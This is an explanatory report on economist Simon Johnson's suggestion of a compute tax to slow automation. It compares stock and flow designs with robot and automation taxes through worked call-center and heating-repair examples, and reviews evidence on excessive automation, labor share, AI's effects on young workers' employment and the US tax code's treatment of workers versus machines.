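# Simon Johnson's case for a compute tax to slow automation

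## What Johnson said and what a compute tax is

On May 6, 2026, the Wall Street Journal quoted the economist Simon Johnson calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation." A compute tax is a tax on the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers used to do. PYMNTS's summary of the article, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), reports that Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the newspaper that half a year earlier people heard of the idea only in select circles.

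Johnson is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007–08. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. He and Acemoglu also wrote *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and who gains from it. His MIT Sloan faculty profile, *Simon Johnson*, lists him as co-director of MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work and as chair of the new AI Economics Institute, a post to which the British government named him in June 2026.

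A media listing, the MIT Stone Center's *What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026), confirms the date and that Johnson appears in the article, but the wording of his remark comes from two opponents of the tax. The longer version, above, is in Michel (2026), *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The economist Brian Albrecht quotes a shorter version, "sensible policy lever to slow down automation," in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). The words "to consider" in the longer version make the remark slightly more tentative. Neither quotation includes a tax rate, a tax base (the thing or activity taxed) or a design, and neither shows whether Johnson had chips, data centers or the use of AI in mind.

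### Chips, tokens and the two forms of the tax

AI developers need processing power to train a model on large amounts of data and then to run it each time someone submits a query, a step called inference. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that both steps run on specialized hardware such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Most of that hardware is in data centers. Providers commonly measure and price the use of a model in tokens, the small units of text or other data that it takes in and produces.

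A government could tax computing equipment or its use. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the two as a stock and a flow in a working paper on public finance for the Brookings Institution. A tax on the stock applies to chips and data centers, for instance as a yearly percentage of their value, and is economically a tax on capital. A tax on the flow applies to what the equipment does, measured in tokens or hours of processing.

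A flow tax would affect automation sooner than a stock tax. An operator owes a stock tax on every chip, busy or idle, so running an installed chip for another hour adds nothing to the tax bill, and the tax works mainly by discouraging further purchases. A flow tax adds to the price of every hour or token, so a firm deciding whether to replace staff with an AI service sees it in the supplier's first quote.

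Faivre and Cen compare three places where a government could charge for use:

- On tokens, the customer would owe the tax and the AI provider would collect it. This base misses most of the computing that goes into training new models, and it gives firms a reason to move work to systems that do not bill by the token.
- On purchases of server time, the buyer would owe the tax and the data-center operator could collect it. Training and inference would both count. Large companies could escape by building their own data centers, unless the tax also covered internal use, and then it would have to be a fixed amount per unit because an internal transfer has no sale price.
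- On the electricity that data centers consume, the operator would both owe and pay. Coverage is widest here, but AI users would feel the tax only through higher prices, and separating AI from other computing in the same building is hard.

Even the token is an awkward unit, because the same sentence yields different numbers of tokens in different languages and with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who argue for research on token taxes in their paper *Position*, therefore want separate rates for different families of models. They would charge a percentage of the provider's token bill, so at 10 percent, a dollar of tokens would carry ten cents of tax.

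Writers use "compute tax" to mean different things. Korinek and Lockwood reserve it for a tax on hardware and call a tax on the hardware's use a token or compute use tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a commentary from the Tax Policy Center in Washington, use it for a charge on the power that trains models. In this report, the term covers taxes on both the stock of hardware and the flow of its use.

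### One call center under five taxes

Robot taxes, automation taxes and general taxes on capital all come up in the same debate, and they are easiest to tell apart by applying each to the same example. Suppose a firm replaces ten call-center workers, each paid $50,000 a year, with an AI service it rents for $300,000 a year. The example is plausible, since Johnson named customer service at banks among the functions where AI can already do much of the work, in an interview with Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*.

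Before any new tax, the firm saves $200,000 a year by switching. It also stops paying the employer's share of US payroll tax, which is 7.65 percent of wages, or $38,250. Suppose the service's data-center operator uses $400,000 worth of chips and buildings to handle this firm's calls and earns 8 percent a year on them, or $32,000. The table shows the yearly tax under hypothetical rates. The last column is for a second firm that buys the same service to help its ten workers and dismisses none of them.

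| Tax | Who owes it | Firm that replaces ten workers | Firm that keeps its workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax on the stock: 3% of the value of chips and data centers | Data-center operator | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Compute tax on the flow: 10% of the AI bill | The firm, through its provider | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Robot tax at the level of the replaced workers' taxes, here 25% of wages | The firm | $125,000 | $0 |
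| Automation tax: 10% of the cost of AI that takes over workers' tasks | The firm | $30,000 | $0 |
| General tax on capital: an extra 10% of the return | All owners of capital, here the operator | $3,200 | $3,200 |

The operator would probably pass on some of its tax by charging more for the service, so the party that owes a tax isn't necessarily the one that bears its cost.

"Robot tax" is the least precise of these labels. The version in the table follows Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who proposed in an interview (Delaney, 2017, *Bill Gates*) that a robot be taxed at a level similar to the $50,000-a-year factory worker it replaces. Korinek and Lockwood use the term for a tax on owning or operating robots, such as a fixed sum per machine each year. Under that definition, the call center would owe nothing, because it has rented software and owns no robot.

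An automation tax depends on what the machine replaces. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, define it as an extra tax that a firm pays when it uses capital for tasks in which labor has a comparative advantage, meaning that people are relatively productive at them compared with machines. A cruder variant, which Irwin and colleagues list among earlier proposals, applies when a firm lays workers off because of automation. The two taxes differ in how they treat a start-up that answers its calls with AI from the first day. The start-up would escape the cruder tax because it has laid off no one, even though a person might well have done the work.

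A general tax on capital is much wider. The first firm would owe it on its furniture, vehicles and computers too, whether or not any of them displaced a worker. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues insist that taxing automation and taxing capital are different policies. A tax on all capital also leads firms to spend less on machines for tasks that machines ought to do. A telephone exchange, for example, would get worse switches without rehiring any operators. An automation tax doesn't affect those tasks and only discourages firms from replacing people in additional ones.

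A compute tax falls between the two. It doesn't apply to the furniture, but it applies to both call centers alike, even though the second has done nothing that a person worried about jobs would want to discourage.

Neither call center would pay anything under one design, which exempts business customers. Korinek and Lockwood favor this exemption and would tax tokens only at the point of final consumption. Irwin and colleagues likewise would not tax a chatbot that one business sells to another. Albrecht objects that a token tax with this exemption is a sales tax on consumer AI services and should not be called a compute tax. The exemption matters for Johnson's purpose because a tax that exempts the employer gives it no reason to keep the ten workers.

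### Slowing automation and raising revenue

The exemption makes sense for people who want the tax to raise money. Johnson's stated aim is to slow automation, but not all supporters of a compute tax share it. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*, another summary of the Journal article, lists redistribution and funding social services among the competing goals. Gates wanted to slow adoption somewhat and also to pay for work with children and the elderly. The AI tax in an article from Rep. Casar's office also has both purposes.

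Gordon and Patel point out that the two aims, slowing automation and raising revenue, conflict. Suppose firms spend $100 billion a year on AI services and the government adds a 20 percent tax. If firms buy as much as before, the government collects $20 billion and automation does not slow. If they cut their spending before tax by half, the government collects $10 billion, and if they give up AI altogether, it collects nothing. A tax can do a little of each, but the more firms cut back, as Johnson wants, the less revenue it raises.

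Some common criticisms therefore do not apply to Johnson's remark. Michel notes that even a 100 percent tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the federal deficit. Albrecht quotes Korinek as expecting a compute tax to raise only a little money. These are good reasons not to fund a welfare program with the tax, but they have little bearing on whether it would slow automation. Albrecht, who thinks the tax is about as bad as a tax can be, treats revenue and slowing automation as separate questions.

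The economics of the two aims also differs. For revenue, Korinek and Lockwood rely on production efficiency, the principle that taxes should not distort how firms combine their inputs. They therefore treat a tax on AI hardware as a secondary option as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. But they also report a result by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that departs from this principle. Where redistributing income is costly, a tax on technology that displaces labor can push firms toward tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood add that similar insights hold for compute and token taxes. Steering technology in this way no longer works once labor has lost most of its value.

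A third aim is tax neutrality between workers and machines. US employers pay social security contributions for every worker but none for AI, so Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposes taxing the tokens a firm uses. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in Chicago Booth Review, he recommends starting with a low rate and raising it gradually. In the call-center example, a 12.75 percent tax on the $300,000 AI bill would equal the $38,250 in payroll tax lost when the workers are replaced. A government that wanted automation to be slower than under a neutral tax system would have to charge more.

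### The argument in five premises

The quotations include Johnson's conclusion but not his reasoning. The following argument is a reconstruction based on research by Johnson, his co-authors and other economists, so he should not be held to its wording.

1. Firms left alone automate more than is good for society as a whole.
2. The tax code adds to this by taxing work more heavily than machines.
3. A tax on compute would slow automation.
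4. A slower pace would do more good than harm.
5. Compute is a suitable thing to tax for this purpose, compared with the alternatives.

The first two premises give different reasons for thinking there is too much automation, and the argument could stand without one of them. When the call center decides whether to automate, it counts its own saving but not what happens to the ten workers afterwards. That omission is harmless if they soon find equally valuable work, but if they spend a year unemployed, the firm's saving overstates the gain to society. The second premise concerns taxes. In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a government that set its taxes on labor and capital at the best levels would have no reason to interfere with automation, so their case depends mostly on this premise. They allow for exceptions, for example where the labor market works worse for some tasks than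 for others. The evidence for the second premise is their estimate of effective tax rates, which Michel disputes. The MIT Stone Center (2026) restates that estimate in *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* as 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment.

There is little dispute about the direction of the effect in the third premise. Albrecht explicitly accepts that taxing something leads to less of it. The size of the effect is less settled. A 10 percent tax on the AI bill would cut the first firm's yearly saving from $238,250 to $208,250, and the workers would still lose their jobs. A firm that stood to save only $20,000 from the same service would now keep its staff. The tax would change only close decisions, and how many of those there are is an empirical question.

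Judging the fourth premise requires comparing gains and losses, since the tax would also fall on uses of AI that displace nobody. Gates wanted delay so that governments could find out which communities were hardest hit and which transition programs worked. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution and say it would slow productivity growth.

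Someone could accept everything so far and still reject the fifth premise. Pascual Restrepo helped produce the estimate behind the second premise, yet he opposes a broad compute tax. He cited drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection to the Journal and asked, as Albrecht quotes him, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, would rather directly correct the imbalance between taxes on workers and taxes on machines. An automation tax would be more precise, falling on the first call center and sparing the second. But someone would have to decide which calls a person would otherwise have answered. A tax office has no record of that, though it can ask to see the bill for the AI service.

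## Why more automation may not help workers

The first premise is that firms left alone automate more than is good for society. This conflicts with the common belief that new machines raise productivity, more productive firms hire more people, competition for workers pushes up wages, and most people end up better off. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call this the "productivity bandwagon" in *Rebalancing AI*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They accept that automation raises productivity but deny that the other steps necessarily follow.

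Automation can raise average output per worker, the usual measure of productivity, without giving employers a reason to hire. An employer deciding whether to take someone on cares about marginal productivity, meaning how much one more worker would add. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) imagines a business that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. If it still serves 400 customers a day, average output rises from 100 customers per worker to 400. But a second attendant would add almost nothing, so the business has no reason to hire one or to raise the first attendant's pay.

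Acemoglu and Johnson contrast automation with software that helps car mechanics work more precisely. Each mechanic then contributes more, and the garage gains more from hiring another.

### A $95 machine and a $40 machine

Automation changes the demand for workers in two opposite ways. It reduces demand when machines take over workers' tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). But it also makes those tasks cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or have money left for other things, which raises demand for workers to produce them. Economists call this the productivity effect. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers the labor share, the part of income that workers receive. Whether it also lowers the total demand for labor depends on the size of the productivity effect.

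Suppose a heating company charges $200 for a repair: $100 for a person to diagnose the fault and $100 for a person to fix it. It does 1,000 repairs a month and, for simplicity, all its revenue goes to wages. A machine then takes over the diagnosis, and the company passes the whole saving on to customers.

| | Person diagnoses | $95 machine | $40 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a repair | $200 | $195 | $140 |
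| Monthly wages, if customers still buy 1,000 repairs | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Monthly saving that customers can spend elsewhere | $0 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Monthly repairs, if halving the price would quadruple sales | 1,000 | 1,052 | 2,041 |
| Monthly wages in that case | $200,000 | $105,200 | $204,100 |

Both machines displace the same people. With the $95 machine, workers lose $100,000 in wages and customers have only $5,000 more to spend, so even if all of that money paid for other people's work, it would replace only a twentieth of the lost wages. This is so-so automation, Acemoglu and Johnson's term for automation that displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. Their example is the self-checkout kiosk, which mostly shifts scanning from employees to customers. The kiosks don't make groceries much cheaper or create new jobs elsewhere.

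The $40 machine frees $60,000 for spending in other industries. If customers buy many more repairs at the lower price, the company may even pay more in wages than before, because each repair still needs a person to fix the boiler. Some of that gain would come from money customers used to spend on other things. Acemoglu and Johnson see something similar in the early car industry, where fast productivity growth also expanded the oil, steel and chemical industries.

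So the most impressive machines are not necessarily the most harmful to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo make this point against what they describe as a common presumption in popular debate. The call center described earlier, which spends $60 on AI for every $100 it used to spend on wages, is somewhere between the two machines.

Even a large cost saving from automation does not guarantee that workers benefit. Cotton spinning became far cheaper in the Industrial Revolution, and at first demand rose for the weavers who used the yarn. Then factories mechanized weaving as well, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century. The mills needed little of the weavers' expertise and hired children and unmarried women at low pay.

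### New tasks

The labor share has not been falling for two centuries, as it should have been if technology only automated work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the fullest recent statement of Johnson's views on the subject, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out that the US labor share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century. Rich countries, which have automated more, also have higher labor shares than poor ones. In 2020 the share was 60.5 percent in Northern America, compared with 43.4 percent in Northern Africa.

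They attribute this to new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist until a technology created it. Henry Ford's assembly lines automated a great deal of work, but they also required designers, machine operators and clerks. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the effect of new tasks a reinstatement effect, and in their framework it always raises the labor share and the demand for labor.

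Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to three changes: automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, new tasks for workers appeared more slowly, and productivity growth slowed. The new tasks also went to different people. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work appeared in factories and offices, where machines were also taking over jobs. After 1980, it shifted toward professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree that the displaced machine operator or clerk did not have.

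Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore care about both the kind and the amount of technology that firms build and buy. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only one of their five categories of technology is unambiguously pro-worker.

| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
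| Labor-augmenting: workers get better at their existing tasks | An electrician swaps a manual cable stripper for an electric one | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: machines get better at their existing tasks | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
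| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics, which need specialist installation | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician take a reading that once needed a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |

The electric cable stripper has an ambiguous effect on electricians, even though it helps them work faster. When every electrician works faster, the price of an installation may fall by a larger percentage than the number of installations rises, and then electricians earn less.

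Most technologies belong to more than one category, and the same AI can serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare an assistant that guides and supports custodial workers in the Pacific Northwest with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology. They call the custodial assistant potentially pro-worker because its designers meant it to support workers' autonomy, but admit they cannot predict whether employers will also use it for surveillance.

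### Why firms might automate too much

Even the $95 machine saves $5 of resources if the person it replaces soon finds equally valuable work. Automation can be excessive only if firms face the wrong prices or incentives.

The best-developed candidate explanation is the wage premium, the amount a job pays above what the worker could earn elsewhere, which economists call a rent. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard and stay. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions does not count as a rent.

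Suppose a technician earns $100 for diagnosing a boiler fault but would produce and earn $74 in the same time in the next-best job, a premium of about 35 percent. A machine that does the diagnosis for $95 saves the company $5, but society spends $95 to free time worth $74 and loses $21. A $40 machine saves the company $60 and gives society a gain of $34. Any machine that costs between $74 and $100 raises the company's profit but leaves the economy worse off, and much so-so automation falls within this range.

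Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. If firms aim automation at jobs with high premiums, the best-paid members of an exposed group should lose most. The largest wage losses were in fact between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. They also measured premiums more directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, the drop in pay after people lose a job, and quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays unusually well. Exposed groups had moved out of high-premium jobs, and on average the jobs they lost had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere.

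They calculate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups since 1980, with 10 of those percentage points coming from lost premiums. Its cost savings would have raised total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by 3 percent over the period. But the targeting of high-premium jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain, leaving a net increase of only 0.3 to 1.3 percent. In MIT's news report *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers’ wages*, Acemoglu offers this as one possible reason why productivity has grown so little despite so many new technologies.

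This is the strongest evidence for the premise, but it has limits. The wage patterns come from data, but the 60 to 90 percent estimate comes from a model in which wage premiums do not shrink when automation threatens a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the inefficiency could disappear where unions and firms bargain over employment as well as pay. Even on their estimates, automation made the country slightly more productive, so the argument is against only some automation. The period studied also ended six years before ChatGPT, so the automation was mostly industrial robots and older software.

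Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson name further market failures but give less evidence for them. Where managers and unions are in conflict, managers may automate to depend less on union members. Developers build what their customers ask for, so if customers want to cut staff costs, tools that need skilled workers will be slow to appear. Large AI companies have already organized themselves around selling automation software, and start-ups follow their lead in the hope of selling to them or being bought by them. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make it cheaper to continue in the same direction than to change.

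Ideology also steers developers away from tools that help workers. The AI field's highest aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, and a developer who expects AGI soon sees little point in building a better tool for electricians.

It is unclear how far these pressures have tilted AI toward automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence and an informal assessment. Johnson was less cautious at the paper's launch, saying, "We are not currently on the pro-worker AI path" (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026). There is also some evidence that AI creates new tasks for workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) reports that in a Danish survey from late 2024, about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks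 because of the technology, and about 17 percent had where employers actively promoted it. These tasks included checking AI output and fitting AI into existing procedures, and they may not require the kind of scarce expertise that raises pay.

### Gans on pro-worker AI

In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the idea of pro-worker technology is confused. Expertise commands a high price partly because few people have it. A technology that expands workers' capabilities makes expertise less scarce and may make it less valuable, so the two halves of the definition conflict. Gans's example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. By the paper's logic, schooling would have mixed effects on workers, yet nobody calls it bad for them.

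Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson could accept most of this. Schooling is expertise-leveling under their scheme, and they write that such technologies have many potential benefits but also create losers. They also note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" are not always the same. But if a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker, showing that AI is not pro-worker does not show that there is too much of it.

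Gans's second objection applies more directly to the case for slowing automation. Economists justify a pollution tax on the grounds that the market fails to price the damage, and Gans does not see a clear equivalent for AI. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, repeats the objection and adds that planners predict badly. For example, cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved the tellers to customer service.

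The wage premium is a fair answer to the question of what is mispriced. The heating company has to pay $100 for time that is worth $74 elsewhere, so it buys machines it otherwise wouldn't. Gans grants that the paper briefly discusses market failure, but he finds it hard to see how the analysis leads to the policies it recommends. His objection is stronger for path dependence and ideology, for which nobody has measured a comparable gap. If developers overlook profitable tools for skilled workers, competitors can profit by building them, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson themselves say that one might expect the market to correct some of this in the long run.

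### Whether capital has gained at workers' expense

Critics of a compute tax also dispute how much labor's share of income has fallen. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report that it fell from 58 percent of US national income in 1981 to 52 percent in 2016, and that in manufacturing it fell from 74 to 46 percent of value added. Michel counters that the labor share is close to its historical average of 69 percent. He says it rose gradually until the early 2000s, declined modestly and has since recovered.

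The 58 and 69 percent figures measure different things. Michel excludes taxes and depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, on the grounds that nobody can spend that money. This is reasonable when software and computers wear out quickly, because replacing them takes a growing part of what capital earns. His series also runs past 2016. Both accounts could therefore be correct, but Michel's makes it harder to claim that workers as a group have been getting a steadily smaller share of income.

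The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, accepts that the labor share has fallen but denies that machines are responsible. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that the share of income going to productive capital, such as machinery and robots, has not risen. Income from housing and self-employment grew instead, and self-employment income is largely pay for work.

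However, housing cannot explain why labor's share of value added in manufacturing fell by 28 percentage points, because that value added includes no homeowners' rent. Automation is only one possible cause, but Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite several studies that associate it with the decline, along with international evidence that supports the link.

A stable national labor share would not settle the dispute. The share could be stable because automation had no effect on workers, or because it displaced many of them while new tasks employed as many others at the same total pay. The wage-premium argument depends on whether people moved from better-paid jobs to worse-paid ones, rather than on the national share. Such moves can happen while the total going to labor stays the same.

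Michel adds that workers can gain even while capital's share of income rises, which is true because 52 percent of a large enough income is more than 58 percent of a smaller one. Michel also says that investment in new technology has mostly complemented workers. But that claim is about investment in general, which includes cable strippers as well as cable-installing robots, so we can infer little from it about the effect of the robots.

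### More capable AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote in February 2026 that AGI was distant and that AI was "not ready to automate most expert work." Much of their optimism about collaboration depended on this. They argued that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, whereas a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often.

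"Not ready" no longer describes AI well for work that people can deliver as a file. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, when the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Tawil reports 4.17 percent for the best system as of March 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index covers only freelance projects done at a computer, so it doesn't measure other expert work, such as an electrician's or a teacher's.

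Suppose a firm pays a professional $100 for a project and can have an AI attempt it for $20, an invented figure that includes the cost of checking the result. If the attempt fails, the professional does the project after all. At the March success rate, the firm would spend about $480 on attempts for each project the AI completed, so it wouldn't use the AI. At the November rate, it would spend about $48. The firm gains once the success rate passes 20 percent, but if the professional's time is worth $74 elsewhere, society gains only above 27 percent. The harmful range from the earlier example lies between those two rates, and the best AI system went from well below it to well above it in eight months. Freelancers probably earn smaller premiums than the 35 percent average, which would make the range even narrower.

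More capable AI therefore weakens the argument from so-so automation, because better and cheaper machines save more, making it harder to claim that the firm gains at society's expense. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledged in 2023 that AI could bring sizable productivity gains as costs fell and reliability improved. Acemoglu's own forecast, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, was much lower. He predicted in 2025 that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In July 2026 he was still calling for a turn away from excessive automation, in an opinion article for *The Atlantic* titled *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*.

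More capable AI strengthens the displacement argument. In the heating example, workers benefited from the $40 machine because a person still had to make the repair and because displaced workers could find other jobs worth $74. An AI that can do many kinds of office work threatens both conditions. If it also takes over the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to, the value of their time elsewhere might fall from $74 to $40. Even the $48 project would then be in the harmful range, as long as the first job still pays $100. Someone who expects very capable AI should worry less about feeble machines and more about whether new tasks will appear quickly enough, which depends partly on how fast automation proceeds.

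### AI and employment in 2026

So far, the effects on jobs are visible mainly among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread loss of jobs in records from ADP, a large American payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

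Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer people rather than laying more off, so an automation tax that applied only to layoffs would miss most of the change.

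Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

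European studies have found much the same pattern. In Germany, the ifo Institute reports in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that employment of people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations while overall employment is stable. For France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

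That last result raises the possibility that young workers are losing ground for reasons other than AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could test this because they linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Average effects on users' earnings and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. But their records end in December 2024, long before AI could complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects.

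Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) report more recent results from 41 countries in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* They use job advertisements to infer which companies have adopted AI, then compare those companies' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other firms. The share of junior staff falls at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grows; the number of juniors changes less. Total employment may have risen modestly. A young applicant could still find it harder to get ahead at such a firm, but these results don't suggest that adopters are replacing their workforces.

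Unemployment has not jumped among new graduates either, whom many expected to suffer first. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US survey data for June, July and August 2026. They found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including those who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result. However, a graduate who settles for work in a café counts as employed, so these figures would not show the loss of a better-paid career.

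The most direct evidence on the first premise comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who classified occupations by whether people using Anthropic's Claude for work mostly handed over whole tasks or mostly worked alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed over tasks. Where people mostly worked alongside Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is roughly what Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's categories would predict. However, the classification reflects the users of one company's product, and people may be quicker to hand over tasks in occupations that were already shrinking.

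## Whether the US tax code favors machines over workers

Taxes can push an employer toward machines even when every other price is right. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, which puts the effective tax rate at 25.5 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. An effective tax rate is the share of the return to work or to an investment that tax takes after all deductions and allowances. Johnson and Acemoglu rely on the paper in their joint work. In October 2026, the MIT Stone Center presented both figures as current rates without recalculating them, so they may no longer hold.

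### The tax on a job

Acemoglu and colleagues define the tax on labor as the gap between what a job costs the employer and what it is worth to the worker, as a share of the cost:

labor tax = [salary × (income tax rate + payroll tax rate) + benefits × (1 − v)] / (salary + benefits)

The income tax rate is about 10 percent, the average for people below the 95th percentile of income. The average excludes higher earners because most jobs at risk of automation are in the middle of the pay scale. The payroll tax rate is 15.3 percent, counting both the employer's and the worker's halves. Benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions are tax-free, but several studies suggest that workers value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents. This value is v in the formula, and the remaining 35 cents count as tax even though no government collects them.

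In a job with $90 of salary and $10 of benefits, 25.3 percent of the salary, or $22.77, goes to tax and the benefits lose $3.50 of their value, so the overall rate is 26.3 percent. At the average rate of 25.5 percent, an employer spends about $134 for a worker to end up with $100.

The higher figure of 33.5 percent includes the benefits that people lose when they start work, because losing them works like a further tax on working. Public spending rose by about $4,900 a year, or roughly 8 percent of average pay, for each person who left employment between 2010 and 2016.

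### The tax on a $1,000 machine

A firm pays tax on its profits, so the tax on a machine depends on when the firm may subtract the machine's cost from its income. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, brings in $1,100 a year later and is then worn out, and the firm pays the current federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent.

If the firm deducts the cost at the end of the year, its taxable profit is $100 and it pays $21 in tax. It keeps $79 on an outlay of $1,000, so the tax lowers its return from 10 percent to 7.9 percent, an effective tax rate of 21 percent.

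If the firm can instead deduct the full $1,000 on the day it buys the machine, its tax bill on other income falls by $210, so the machine costs it $790 after tax. A year later it owes 21 percent of the whole $1,100, or $231, and keeps $869, which is 10 percent more than $790. The government has in effect put up 21 percent of the price and taken 21 percent of the proceeds, so the firm earns the same return on its own money as it would without any tax. This treatment, called expensing, makes the effective tax rate on such a machine zero.

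In a third case, the firm borrows its $790, as companies often do. At 10 percent, it pays $79 in interest, which it can also deduct, saving another $16.59 in tax. The machine only just covers its costs before tax, but the firm ends the year almost $17 ahead. Its effective tax rate is negative, so the tax system subsidizes the purchase.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a general version of this arithmetic, which also works for machines that last many years. For a corporation that raises the money from shareholders, it is:

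1/(1 − T) = 1/(1 − e) × [ ((r + d)/r) × ((1 − a × c)/(1 − c)) − d/r ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| T | Effective tax rate on the machine | The result |
| r | Yearly return that shareholders require, before their own taxes | 4.36% |
| d | Share of its value that the machine loses each year through wear and changing prices | About 15% for equipment, 25% for software |
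| c | Average tax rate on corporate profits | 35% in 2000, 17.5% in 2018 |
| a | Value today of the deductions that each dollar of spending brings | 1 if the firm deducts everything at once, otherwise less |
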